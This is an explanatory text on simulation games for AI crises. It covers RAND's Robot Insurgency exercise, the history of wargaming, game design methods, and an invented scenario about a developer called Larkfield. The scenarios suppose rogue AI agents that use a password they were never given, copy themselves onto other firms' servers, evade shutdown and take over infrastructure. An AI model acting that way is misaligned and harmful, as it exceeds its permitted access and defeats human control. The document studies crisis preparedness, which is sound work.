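# Simulation Games for AI Crises: Escalation and Incident Response

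## What an AI crisis game is and what it asks

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people play government officials or company executives and decide how to handle an invented emergency involving advanced artificial intelligence. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one such game four times in 2025. Its players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President. In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The committee has to recommend a response even though nobody knows who carried out the attack.

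*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes this game, called Robot Insurgency, in enough detail to illustrate most of the basic terms. A *wargame* is a simulation in which people make decisions in a made-up conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Robot Insurgency is a *tabletop exercise*, a lighter kind of wargame in which players talk through their response to a scenario, usually in a few hours. RAND's version takes two hours, is for 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. One playing of a scenario with one group is a *run*. Each run is divided into *turns*, in which players receive information and make decisions before the scenario moves forward. Robot Insurgency has two turns. The second takes place a week after the first and opens with the news that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act on their own, carried out the attack and are now spreading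 through digital systems worldwide. New information that players receive during a game, such as this news, is called an *inject*.

*Adjudication* means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions, by rules, dice or expert judgement. Robot Insurgency needs little of it, because the organisers wrote the second turn in advance. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compile the notes from several runs into an *after-action report*, which describes what players decided and what the organisers concluded. The analysts also look for missing *playbooks*, which are response plans written before a crisis that set out who does what and when. The players of Robot Insurgency wanted one for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, among other things, and did not believe that the United States had one.

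### Two meanings of escalation

People who work on AI crises use "escalation" for two different things. *Conflict escalation* means that a confrontation between states or other actors grows in intensity or scope, for example when one side mobilises, the other fires, and the first fires back with something bigger. *Incident escalation* means passing an incident to a higher authority, which can happen without any confrontation growing worse. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that an agent has copied itself to outside servers. She tells the head of security, who tells the chief executive, who rings a government agency.

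Players are usually trying to avoid conflict escalation, but they often need more incident escalation. Failing to escalate an incident can also make a conflict worse. If a company in the Robot Insurgency world knew in the first hour that its agents were loose and kept quiet, the committee would spend the following week debating whether to confront China.

### What the players have to decide

A *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, may be the first to see that something is wrong. It must decide whether to stop the system, which can mean cutting off customers based on an ambiguous log file. It must also decide whom to tell, how soon, and what to disclose. A full technical account may help both defenders and attackers, and may expose the company to lawsuits.

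Few of the early games included that role. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an exception, developed at Cambridge and elsewhere. One version has eight players: the president and the defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet and at Tencent. Every turn, each organisation divides a limited stock of AI "talent" among projects and chooses whether to pursue them publicly or in secret. The designers soon found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what the head of an AI laboratory can do. When someone who has never worked in such a company plays a company role, their choices are a weak guide to what the company would do.

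A government has different problems, starting with *attribution*, which means establishing who or what caused an attack. Attribution mattered so much in Robot Insurgency because the best response to an attack by China would be very hard to combine with the best response to an attack by a rogue AI agent. Players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for pre-empting Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. An attack by a rogue AI agent called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

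The government must also decide what to shut down, knowing little about which systems are vulnerable or whether a shutdown on that scale is even possible. It must decide whether to retaliate and against what. Once the culprit turned out to be software, players considered options from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. The government must also decide whether to call a rival. In the second turn, players in all four runs thought cooperation with China was vital and wished they already had a back channel.

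Robot Insurgency gave nobody a company role, yet its players kept bringing up companies. They noted that AI expertise is mostly in the private sector, and that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Much of what the government knows therefore depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. A game whose players are all officials has to supply that information through the script.

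### Where the games come from

Political crisis games like these go back to the mid-1950s, when two divisions at RAND built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of that episode, one division tried and failed to fit human behaviour into game-theory matrices. The other division's version, built by social scientists, became the model for games at universities and the State Department.

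The economist Thomas Schelling, who had earlier run wargames at RAND, supplied the idea for Proud Prophet, a top-secret Pentagon game that began on 13 June 1983 and was played around the clock on 12 days over seven weeks. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reconstructs it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, mainly from the accounts of two insiders and a newspaper article. Several hundred people took part. The blue team followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. The red team, drawn from Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, made the final decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved.

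The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to identify its source. A conventional invasion followed, then Soviet chemical strikes on NATO air bases. When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery, and the red team replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and then to strategic weapons aimed at military targets. Each side explained every step over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. The blue team reached the last stage of its doctrine, a general nuclear response, and Weinberger ordered it. The game ended with half a billion dead, though neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war.

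American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game they refused. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, one of the insiders, Weinberger and Vessey then discarded several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) credits the game with helping to shift US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The game was weaker evidence than its influence suggests, because the "Soviets" who refused to stop were Americans and so could not establish what Moscow would have done. It did test the existing plans, by showing what happened when capable people applied them in earnest.

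RAND's "Day After" method, on which Smith and colleagues modelled their AI exercises, is much cheaper. It took shape in a study of nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) summarise in *"The Day After..." Study*. Groups of six to 12 players acted as advisers to the President and wrote him a memo at each of three steps. On "the day of", the nuclear balance had changed, for example because a new power was brandishing a weapon. On "the day after", someone had used a nuclear weapon. The players then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered which policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. More than 200 people played in at least one of four scenarios.

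Millot and colleagues explain why they chose this format, and their reasons still apply. A literature review would have covered only people who publish. Interviews took too long. A survey would have lacked a random sample, and its percentages would have suggested more precision than the team could claim. They also considered a two-sided game, in which a second team plays the new nuclear power. That would have tested the players' ideas against other players' views, but the games might have differed too much to compare well, and running them would have distracted the researchers from observing. Robot Insurgency uses the same format, with nobody playing China or the AI.

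In 1995 RAND moved the method from nuclear crises to digital ones. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises that brought senior security officials together with people from the telecommunications and information-systems industries. In the scenario reported in Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), cash machines at the two largest bank chains in Georgia malfunction, CNN reports that Iran may be hiring computer experts to attack Western economies, and then CNN loses its satellite signal. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) observed that players took the threat more seriously the more they learned and debated. They may have been learning something true, or they may have become alarmed because they spent a few hours inside an alarming story, and the exercise could not distinguish between these explanations.

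Games about AI itself appeared around 2020. When Avin and colleagues published their paper, they had held more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants, and knew of no earlier use of role-play to study AI futures. Their early games explored the long term, with each turn covering one or two years and each game four to 16 years. A facilitator decided the results of the players' actions. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and reports that someone had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. RAND's exercises cover a single week, in a crisis set only 12 to 18 months ahead.

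### Why play a game at all

The designers of Robot Insurgency wanted to study *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and cannot readily be stopped. They had no case on that scale to learn from, just as the planners of 1983 had no nuclear war between superpowers to study. Smith and colleagues justify their method by citing "What Can You Learn from a Game?", a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, who worked on environmental policy and negotiation.

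The blog post *Parson* (2007), which summarises the chapter, gives Parson's fairly cautious answer to his own question by assessing four possible uses of games. He thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments, because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. He doubted that they could teach decision-makers the essentials of a problem, because the designers would first have to understand it correctly themselves. He saw more promise in using games to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, though few people had tried. He judged that most of their value to date had come from prompting creative thought and fresh insight, which requires that players be free to criticise the game itself in a sober debriefing afterwards.

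His doubt about teaching applies with some force to AI. Designers who use a game to teach officials how a loss of control unfolds are passing on their own guesses. It is safer to use the game to ask officials what they would want to know and could not find out, because this requires the designers to claim less.

Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, also explained why the standard tools for advising on climate policy, computer models and expert panels, fall short. A model can project how people will react when they are numerous and act through markets, but it does badly when the actors who matter are "few, large, and make discrete strategic choices". He noted that nobody can work out the effect of an American carbon tax without considering how the oil exporters in OPEC would respond. He called this "strategic uncertainty". An AI crisis that depends on a handful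 of companies and two leading states involves a great deal of it, and a game deals with it by putting people in those positions and watching what they choose.

A forecast estimates whether or when something will happen, while a crisis game starts from the premise that it has happened and explores what people do next. Four runs of Robot Insurgency can't be used to estimate how likely a robot insurgency is. Avin and colleagues do claim some forecasting value for role-play, citing work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong. In that work, people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions far better than people, experts included, who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. This is encouraging for disputes between parties whose aims are roughly known, but much less helpful for a rogue agent whose aims are unknown.

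In a drill, players rehearse an existing response, so the organisers can judge whether they got it right. A crisis game is suited to the earlier stage, when there is no agreed response and the organisers want to find out what a plan would need to contain.

### Unclassified and iterative games

An unclassified game uses no secret information, so its organisers can invite people without security clearances and publish both the design and the results. Millot and colleagues issued a companion volume with the materials needed to stage their exercises again. The after-action report of Proud Prophet, a classified game, remains so heavily redacted that Jones could not find its official findings in it. But players of an unclassified game have to guess at what the government can really do, whereas Proud Prophet's players worked with actual war plans.

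An iterative game is one that its designers run repeatedly and revise between runs. RAND played Robot Insurgency with four different groups over two months, making small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action. Smith and colleagues planned further versions that might test, for example, whether it helps players to be able to attribute the attack quickly. Avin and colleagues spent two years on free-form games before they wrote fixed rules. Repetition shows whether a reaction is particular to one group or recurs in others, though it is harder to say how much a few runs can prove. The RAND centre behind Robot Insurgency states in RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run "hundreds" of simulations, while the after-action report on Robot Insurgency covers four.

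## How a game is designed, run and revised

RAND runs Robot Insurgency and its other AI crisis scenarios through Infinite Potential, a platform for taking one basic exercise, the "Day After AGI" game, to many different groups. By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. The average was about 27 player-hours a run, equivalent to 13 people playing for two hours. By August 2026 RAND put the total number of runs in the "hundreds". The format is simple enough to show each design choice clearly, and other organisers have made different choices at almost every point.

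*Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which grew out of discussions at the US Naval War College about how professional wargames fail, breaks a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, participants, analysis and audience. Each element can fail by itself, so a vivid scenario played by well-chosen officials will still yield little if the notetakers record the wrong things.

### The question and the scenario

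Designers begin by deciding who is supposed to learn. NATO's wargaming handbook distinguishes analytic games, where observers learn from the players' decisions, from learning games, where the players themselves learn. RAND's exercises are mainly analytic. Smith and colleagues set out three questions for the series: what players were trying to make sense of and what information they looked for, what capabilities they wished they had, and what playbooks they thought somebody needed to write. All three concern what is missing when a crisis begins rather than which response works best. This explains much of the format, since the organisers need a conversation that exposes gaps and don't need a winner.

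A scenario then has to provoke that conversation. RAND described how it chose one for its 1995 exercises on information warfare. The designers considered four crises: an Iranian attempt to overthrow the Saudi monarchy, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, the smuggling of nuclear material out of a weak Russia, and a second Mexican revolution. The first two looked strongest, so the team compared them point by point. In the China scenario, the threat of nuclear war could easily have taken over the discussion. That scenario also needed a new, untested structure, and it would have tempted players to talk about American cyberattacks when the study was about defence. The team chose the Iran scenario because players already knew the Persian Gulf, the team could reuse a structure from earlier games, and the crisis raised more of the policy issues on its list.

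Several of those reasons were practical and unrelated to how likely each crisis was. The designers also admitted packing the most serious threats they had come across into one short period. They built the crisis to be instructive, so reading it as their forecast would be a mistake.

RAND wants each AI scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to much more powerful AI. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues combined two risks, AI-enabled cyberattack and loss of control, reasoning that a rogue agent would at first have to act through computer networks anyway. They told players to assume that technology and politics would barely change in the 12 to 18 months before the crisis, except where the scenario specified changes. Players can then rely on what they know about today's agencies and allies, which saves a lot of explanation, but the scenario dates quickly.

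### Players and what they know

In RAND's game, all the players sit on one committee. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting, and so can steer the discussion without leaving the role. Smith and colleagues ask for "light roleplay". The player in the Treasury seat, for example, speaks for the Treasury's interests and responsibilities but need not imitate any actual secretary. Players therefore don't need to be good actors, and they can recommend what seems sensible to them, which may differ from what the department would do.

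To find players, the RAND team started with government offices that handle AI policy, then added national security agencies whose work AI might affect. It also followed up recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. The team deliberately mixed technical and non-technical people, but officials who think the topic is overblown were less likely to take part, so a group like this may agree that a threat is serious more readily than a real cabinet would.

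Other designers divide the players into teams. The Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes an exercise for finding cyber weaknesses in American military systems. It has a leadership team, a team that tries to carry out a realistic military operation, and a team that plays the attackers. An opposing team can find a weakness that the organisers never thought of, whereas RAND's committee faces only the threats that RAND has written down.

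Designers must also settle what players know at the start. In RAND's game, a subject-matter expert briefs the whole group and players can then ask questions, so everybody works from the same facts. Robot Insurgency leaves the culprit out of the first briefing because its designers wanted to see how people cope without knowing who is responsible. A cyber exercise described by its designer in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, did the opposite. Its scenario stated that named intelligence agencies had high confidence about who was responsible. Teams had 10 to 20 minutes to prepare advice for a mock president, and without that information they might have spent the time on attribution and never reached a proposal. So a designer should supply a fact unless the game is about the uncertainty surrounding it.

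A designer who uses several teams can also give each one different facts. This matters for AI incidents because the developer and the government will probably each know things the other doesn't. A game with one committee and one briefing can't show what happens when the two don't share that information.

### Turns and adjudication

Both turns of RAND's game follow the same order. The expert briefs the players and they ask questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences, and they finish by making a recommendation to the President. Some of the options come from papers by the players' fictional staffs. These papers help players who have only just heard of the crisis, but they also influence the result, because a listed option is easier to choose than one a player has to invent.

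The second turn usually makes the crisis worse or takes it in an unexpected direction. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that adapted the RAND method for Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each country. In the first turn, criminals were using a model from a company that the government had backed, so the government had some leverage over the developer. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model that was *open-weight*, meaning that anyone could download and run it, which made leverage over one developer much less useful.

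Two hours gives each of 13 people only about nine minutes, less the time spent on briefings. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full day with Canada's Privy Council Office. The *Scenarios Workshop Facilitation Guide* (2023), from the American cyber defence agency CISA, tells organisers to send players the scenario at least a week ahead. RAND asks for no preparation, so that it can repeat the game often and with busy people. The drawback is that players with no background in AI learn the subject from the briefing, so their conclusions depend heavily on what the expert told them.

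After players act, somebody may have to decide what happens. Suppose the players order that a data centre where a rogue agent is running be isolated. There are three common ways to decide whether that works.

- *Free discussion.* The players argue it out and the facilitator goes with the view of the room. This is quick and brings people's assumptions into the open, but the most confident speaker may win.
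- *Expert ruling.* An umpire who knows the subject announces the result. An umpire can deal with actions that nobody foresaw, though there are few people with any experience of containing a rogue agent, and a different umpire might rule differently.
- *Dice.* The experts agree on a chance, say six in ten, and somebody rolls a ten-sided die. The players can see that luck plays a part and have less reason to quarrel with the umpire. The six in ten is still a guess.

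Dice also make runs harder to compare. If isolating the data centre works six times in ten, the chance that four runs all get the same result is 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or about 16 per cent. In the other 84 per cent of cases, some groups start the second turn with the agent contained and others with it still loose, so they face different situations from then on.

RAND's pre-written second turn avoids the problem because every group faces the same crisis, whatever it did in the first turn. But a group that shuts down half the country's networks and a group that does nothing both hear that the agents have spread around the world, so players have little chance to find out whether their decisions were any good. This is acceptable for studying which information and plans people turn to, but it would be a poor way to choose between two responses.

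### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker records each RAND session under three headings taken from the research questions: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Notetakers write down both what players ask for and what their discussion implies. If players spend ten minutes arguing about which power stations to disconnect, the notetaker may record a need for a list of vulnerable infrastructure even if nobody requests one. This takes judgement, so two notetakers might record the same discussion differently. CISA's guide addresses this with a pre-workshop briefing for facilitators and the people responsible for documentation.

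The headings also influence the findings. A notetaker with a column for missing capabilities will find some to list in any crisis. A long list shows that players felt ill-equipped, but it doesn't show that every capability on it is worth buying.

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first decisions given what they now know. Some groups also *backcast*, which means working backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or reduced the damage. The original "Day After" games devoted a whole step to this question. The AI version makes it optional, which is a loss because backcasting is the part of a game that most directly produces suggestions for what to do now. At least two of the four Robot Insurgency groups did it. They considered building shutdown switches into networked products and raised security and civil rights objections that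 people might have skipped in the middle of an emergency.

Players can also check the record. OpAnalytics, a guide to discussion-based wargames, recommends sending participants a short "quick look report" that paraphrases what they said, so they can confirm or correct it. The guide warns against committing to any contentious result at that stage, since a later review of the notes may reveal flaws in it.

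When comparing runs, Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised each point. All four discussed who was behind the attack, two discussed how the public would react, and only one noted that a rogue agent might have compromised the telephone network. This count helps to separate shared concerns from one person's preoccupation, but it doesn't measure importance. The point about telephones affects almost every plan that the other three groups made.

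### Changing the game between runs

Designers rarely get a game right the first time. An inject may confuse players, or a course of action may be so obviously bad that nobody discusses it. Smith and colleagues based their small changes to Robot Insurgency on earlier runs, aiming to sharpen the discussion. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recommends planning some series of games so that designers can apply the lessons of each game to the next.

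Every such change makes it harder to compare the runs. If the fourth group acts more cautiously than the first, the new wording may be the reason, or the new people may be. The groups in Robot Insurgency were very different from each other, as the participant numbers from Smith and colleagues show:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
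| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official. The script also changed between the runs, so if the two groups disagreed, it is nearly impossible to tell whether the players or the script caused the difference. Agreement between them still has some value, because it held despite both changes.

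RAND revised its 1995 exercise as the series went on. The team tried it on its own staff in Washington and Santa Monica in February, and then on outside experts and retired generals and admirals. Two-star officers played in late April and four-star officers in May, alongside industry executives of similar seniority. More than 170 people took part in all. As the designers grew more confident in the cyber threats they had collected, they gave those threats a larger role and conventional fighting a smaller one. This order of play made sensible use of senior people's time, since others had already debugged the game. But a difference between the experts' views in March and the four-star officers' views in May could simply reflect the different versions they played.

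Even if a game is unchanged, the same players might act differently on a second attempt, as the article in War on the Rocks points out. Organisers who want to make comparisons need a stricter design. Another RAND method, for comparing ways of organising a military command, uses set measures of risk and resilience, a preparation session, and one or two days with 12 to 24 participants, which is more time than most cabinet-level officials could give.

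As a middle course, organisers can revise the game freely during the first few runs and then freeze it. If they later need to change something, they can change only that, leave the first turn alone, and record the change. They can then still compare a new group's behaviour in the first turn with that of earlier groups, even when the second turn is new.

RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency include more ambitious changes. Smith and colleagues say that future players may get quick attribution, a version of the scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure, or finished playbooks to criticise, all of which earlier players asked for. Organisers could then begin to explore how much these changes help. For example, if later players learn within an hour who was behind the attack and still can't agree on what to do, then attribution was only part of the problem.

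How designers describe a new capability strongly affects how valuable it appears. An attribution tool that is always right will look like an excellent investment in any game. A fairer test would give players a tool that takes six hours to produce a result with 80 per cent confidence, and would have China call that result a fabrication.

The platform is large enough for this sort of work, but its 52 runs are spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs about a Chinese race for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs, with 119 participants, about AI-designed viruses. RAND also intends to compare results across scenarios. A capability that players want in a cyberattack, a pandemic and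 a race with China is a better candidate for funding than one that comes up in only one scenario.

### Playing without secrets

Few people who build AI systems hold security clearances, so an unclassified game is often the only kind they can join. RAND's AI games have included industry leaders and international partners, and Shamir and colleagues could take essentially the same exercise to three European governments and publish what they learned. Publication also lets anyone criticize a game, for example by objecting to the composition of the four Robot Insurgency groups.

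Players in an unclassified game must guess at the government's real capabilities and plans, and at any legal authority that is itself secret. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency who saw no American plan for shutting down compromised systems may well have been right. But if a classified plan existed, most of the players would not have known about it, and an official who did know could not have said so. An unclassified game can therefore overstate how unprepared a government is.

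The finding is still worth taking seriously because the fourth group consisted of 11 current and former officials, many of the kind who would staff such a meeting. A plan that none of them knew about would have helped them little in the first hours of a crisis. The result is therefore decent evidence about what officials know, though weaker evidence about what plans the government has.

Omissions can distort play even when secrecy is not the cause. The 1995 team left American cyberattacks out of its games because its sponsor wanted a study of defence. The designers conceded that this was rather like asking people to consider missile defences without mentioning America's own nuclear weapons. Players kept wanting to discuss attacking, so the crisis steps acknowledged that a president would be making such decisions but did not explore them.

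One remedy is to invent the details that players can't be told. The organisers hand out a sheet saying, for example, that the government can cut off any data centre on its territory within two hours, and players take that as fact. They can then discuss how to use the power, but not whether it exists. Another remedy is to play the same scenario twice, once in the open and once with security-cleared officials who can see the real plans. The second group could check which of the first group's gaps are real, but its organisers could publish very little of what it found.

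Choosing an organiser involves a similar trade-off. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the Defense Department gets its wargames from internal organisations, federally funded research centres and contractors, which differ in access to information, expertise and independence. An internal office may know more about real capabilities, while an outside one may find it easier to report that a plan failed.

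### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the companies. The research question is what a developer wants to know before it tells the government about an incident, and what the government does in the meantime. Like RAND's game, this one has two turns and lasts two hours, but it has two teams of four in separate rooms. A controller carries messages between them. After a ten-minute introduction, each turn lasts 40 minutes, and the debrief takes the last half-hour.

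The company team plays the chief executive, the head of security, the chief lawyer and the engineer in charge of agents at Larkfield, a frontier developer. At nine in the morning they learn that an agent under test sent thousands of requests to outside addresses overnight. Nine of those addresses belong to Corran, which processes card payments. The log shows the agent trying a password that Larkfield never gave it, then stops 11 minutes before an engineer ended the test. Finding out whether the password worked will take six hours. The same model is running in the systems of 3,000 customers.

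The government team consists of a White House official, the head of a cyber agency, a senior police investigator and someone from the Treasury. They know that Corran reported an intrusion at six o'clock and that card payments are failing in four states. Intelligence analysts think, with low confidence, that the methods look like those of a hacking group linked to a foreign state. The team has heard nothing about Larkfield.

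Larkfield can suspend the model for all its customers, suspend only its own tests, call Corran privately, tell the government, or wait for the full analysis. The government can take Corran offline, warn other payment firms, ask every frontier developer whether it has seen anything odd, or start preparing to publicly accuse the foreign state. The controller rules on anything else the players try. The designers have decided that the password worked and that a copy of the agent is now running on one of Corran's servers, but neither team knows this.

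Turn 2 starts at three in the afternoon, and both teams receive the same inject. Corran's staff have found the copy and seen Larkfield's name in its files. The copy has already used Corran's connections to reach a bank, and suspending the model at Larkfield has no effect on the copy. The government team must decide what to do about its draft accusation, and Larkfield must explain what it knew at nine o'clock.

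In this imagined first run, part of the combined notetakers' sheet reads as follows:

| Minute | Team | What happened | Entered as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Company | Lawyer asks whether "may have entered" is enough to require a report | Key issue, stated |
| 27 | Government | Agency head wants to ask developers about overnight activity, but nobody knows whom to ring | Playbook, implied: a contact list |
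| 44 | Company | Team votes three to one to wait for the full analysis | Decision |
| 47 | Government | Team starts drafting an accusation against the foreign state | Decision |
| 63 | Company | Engineer has no way of stopping a copy on another firm's server | Capability, stated |
| 101 | Both | Chief executive says in the debrief that she would have answered if the government had rung | Key issue, stated |

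The delay in escalating the incident from the company to the government nearly led to conflict escalation between two states. The last entry suggests a cause that the organisers can test. Their only change for the second run is to give the government team a one-page playbook with three questions to ask and the telephone number of a duty officer at every frontier developer.

If the second government team calls Larkfield within ten minutes and gets the truth, the list may be the reason, or the company's lawyer may have been less cautious than in the first run. Distinguishing the two would take several more runs with the list and a few without it. If the lawyer declines to answer the team's call, then the chief executive in the first run was wrong about what she needed or described her own conduct too favorably in the debrief, and the third version should give the company some legal protection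 for speaking early.

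## Government games about AI agents out of control

RAND's Robot Insurgency gives its players much the same role as the government team in the Larkfield example, but the damage is far worse and there is no company team. Smith and colleagues set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. The players' options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against a state that seems to be involved.

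Fifty people played in the four runs, which began in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former officials, seven principals and ten staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as War, State and the Treasury, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. In two groups, senior people played posts they knew firsthand.

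Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, however, leaving six among the 39 players in the other three. The counts from Smith and colleagues don't show which groups raised each point. A reaction that appeared in all four runs must have come up among the officials too, but one that appeared in only one or two may have come from analysts alone.

### The attribution dilemma

Players couldn't settle on a response without first judging who was behind the attack, because each of the main suspects called for a different one:

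| Suspected culprit | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China is the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads | Rapid cooperation |

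If the United States rushes forces towards Taiwan, Chinese leaders will probably prepare for war and are unlikely to join American engineers in locking down networks. If the United States asks Beijing for help after a Chinese attack, it loses time and may show China its weakest systems. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a rogue agent can keep spreading in the meantime.

A calculation that was not part of the game shows how much evidence the committee would need. Let *p* be the probability that China was responsible, *M* the harm from mobilising against China if it is innocent, and *C* the harm from seeking its help if it is guilty. Mobilising has the lower expected harm only when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or when *p* is greater than *M*/(*M* + *C*). A player who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will mobilise once *p* passes 50 per cent. A player who thinks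 a needless confrontation with a nuclear power is four times as bad as seeking help from a guilty China will wait until *p* passes 80 per cent. If an intelligence report raised *p* from 40 to 70 per cent, the first player would mobilise and the second would not. Better attribution would help the committee, but its members could still disagree about whether to mobilise.

Players wanted China's cooperation against both terrorists and a rogue agent, so the plan for responding to a Chinese attack conflicted most with the other two. This suggests that investigators could first try to quickly rule out an order from Beijing, a more modest goal than identifying the culprit. The committee could then ask China for help while the rest of the investigation continues.

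AI agents also make it harder to define who is responsible for an attack. Players wanted a reliable way to trace an agent's origin or owner, and to know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. An agent built in a Chinese laboratory may have escaped without anyone ordering an attack, and terrorists may have stolen an agent built in California. A tool that only identifies the model could therefore lead the committee to blame the wrong party.

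To answer such questions, players wanted to capture copies of the agent and study them very quickly. They weren't sure who should do this. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a standing arrangement with AI companies, which employ most of the people with the necessary skills.

All four groups also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This makes the dilemma worse, because fear of another attack gives a committee reason to hurry when it also has reason to wait until it can identify the culprit. It may then act before it knows who was responsible, which is one way an accident can escalate into conflict.

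### Acting without knowing the culprit

Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and called them "no-regret" options. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

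These are sensible first steps, but some have drawbacks despite being called "no-regret". Isolating a data centre cuts off its legitimate customers. At least some players in every run also thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and wanted a playbook for continuing to develop it during the crisis. That work also needs data centres, so somebody would have to decide which ones to keep connected. And a rival state could mistake a sudden effort to protect military communications for preparation for war.

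Shutdowns were harder to plan. All four groups wanted to switch off infected or vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were in use across the country or which were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers whole sectors of the economy, which is too broad for an official who has to decide within hours which pumping stations to disconnect.

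The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines. Many robots come from abroad, so an American shutdown order might depend on a foreign manufacturer's cooperation. Even a willing manufacturer may be unable to help if its off switch works through software that the agent already controls. Some players proposed building physical switches into the machines, which is possible for new products but does little for those already in use. They also wanted manual backups to keep essential services going after a shutdown.

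Players also worried about side effects and asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Disconnecting a water plant to protect it can leave the same households without water as a successful attack would. The committee can't judge whether disconnecting it is worthwhile without knowing how likely an attack is and how quickly engineers could restart the plant. An agency could do much of this analysis in advance, and it would be just as useful against a human attacker.

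### Facing the agents

By turn 2, the agents have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. Players asked for a psychological analysis of the agents to work out the agents' goals and perhaps find a way to talk to them. Until players had that analysis, the usual threats and offers of statecraft were of little use, since they work only on an opponent that cares about what is being threatened or offered.

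Players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. They also wanted rules of engagement (rules on when and how the military may use force) for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. The most drastic option they raised, electromagnetic-pulse weapons, could easily destroy equipment the country needs for its recovery.

Players worried about recovery in every run. They thought the agents might have compromised critical infrastructure so badly that engineers couldn't repair it, and wanted clean backups for services such as finance, food and health care. The backups would have to be out of the agents' reach, because a backup connected to the same network may already be infected.

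Every group's plan depended on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, and it asked for a trusted way to communicate outside that network. This request is more basic than most of the others, because a shutdown order can't work unless it arrives, and it would be dangerous if agents could forge one.

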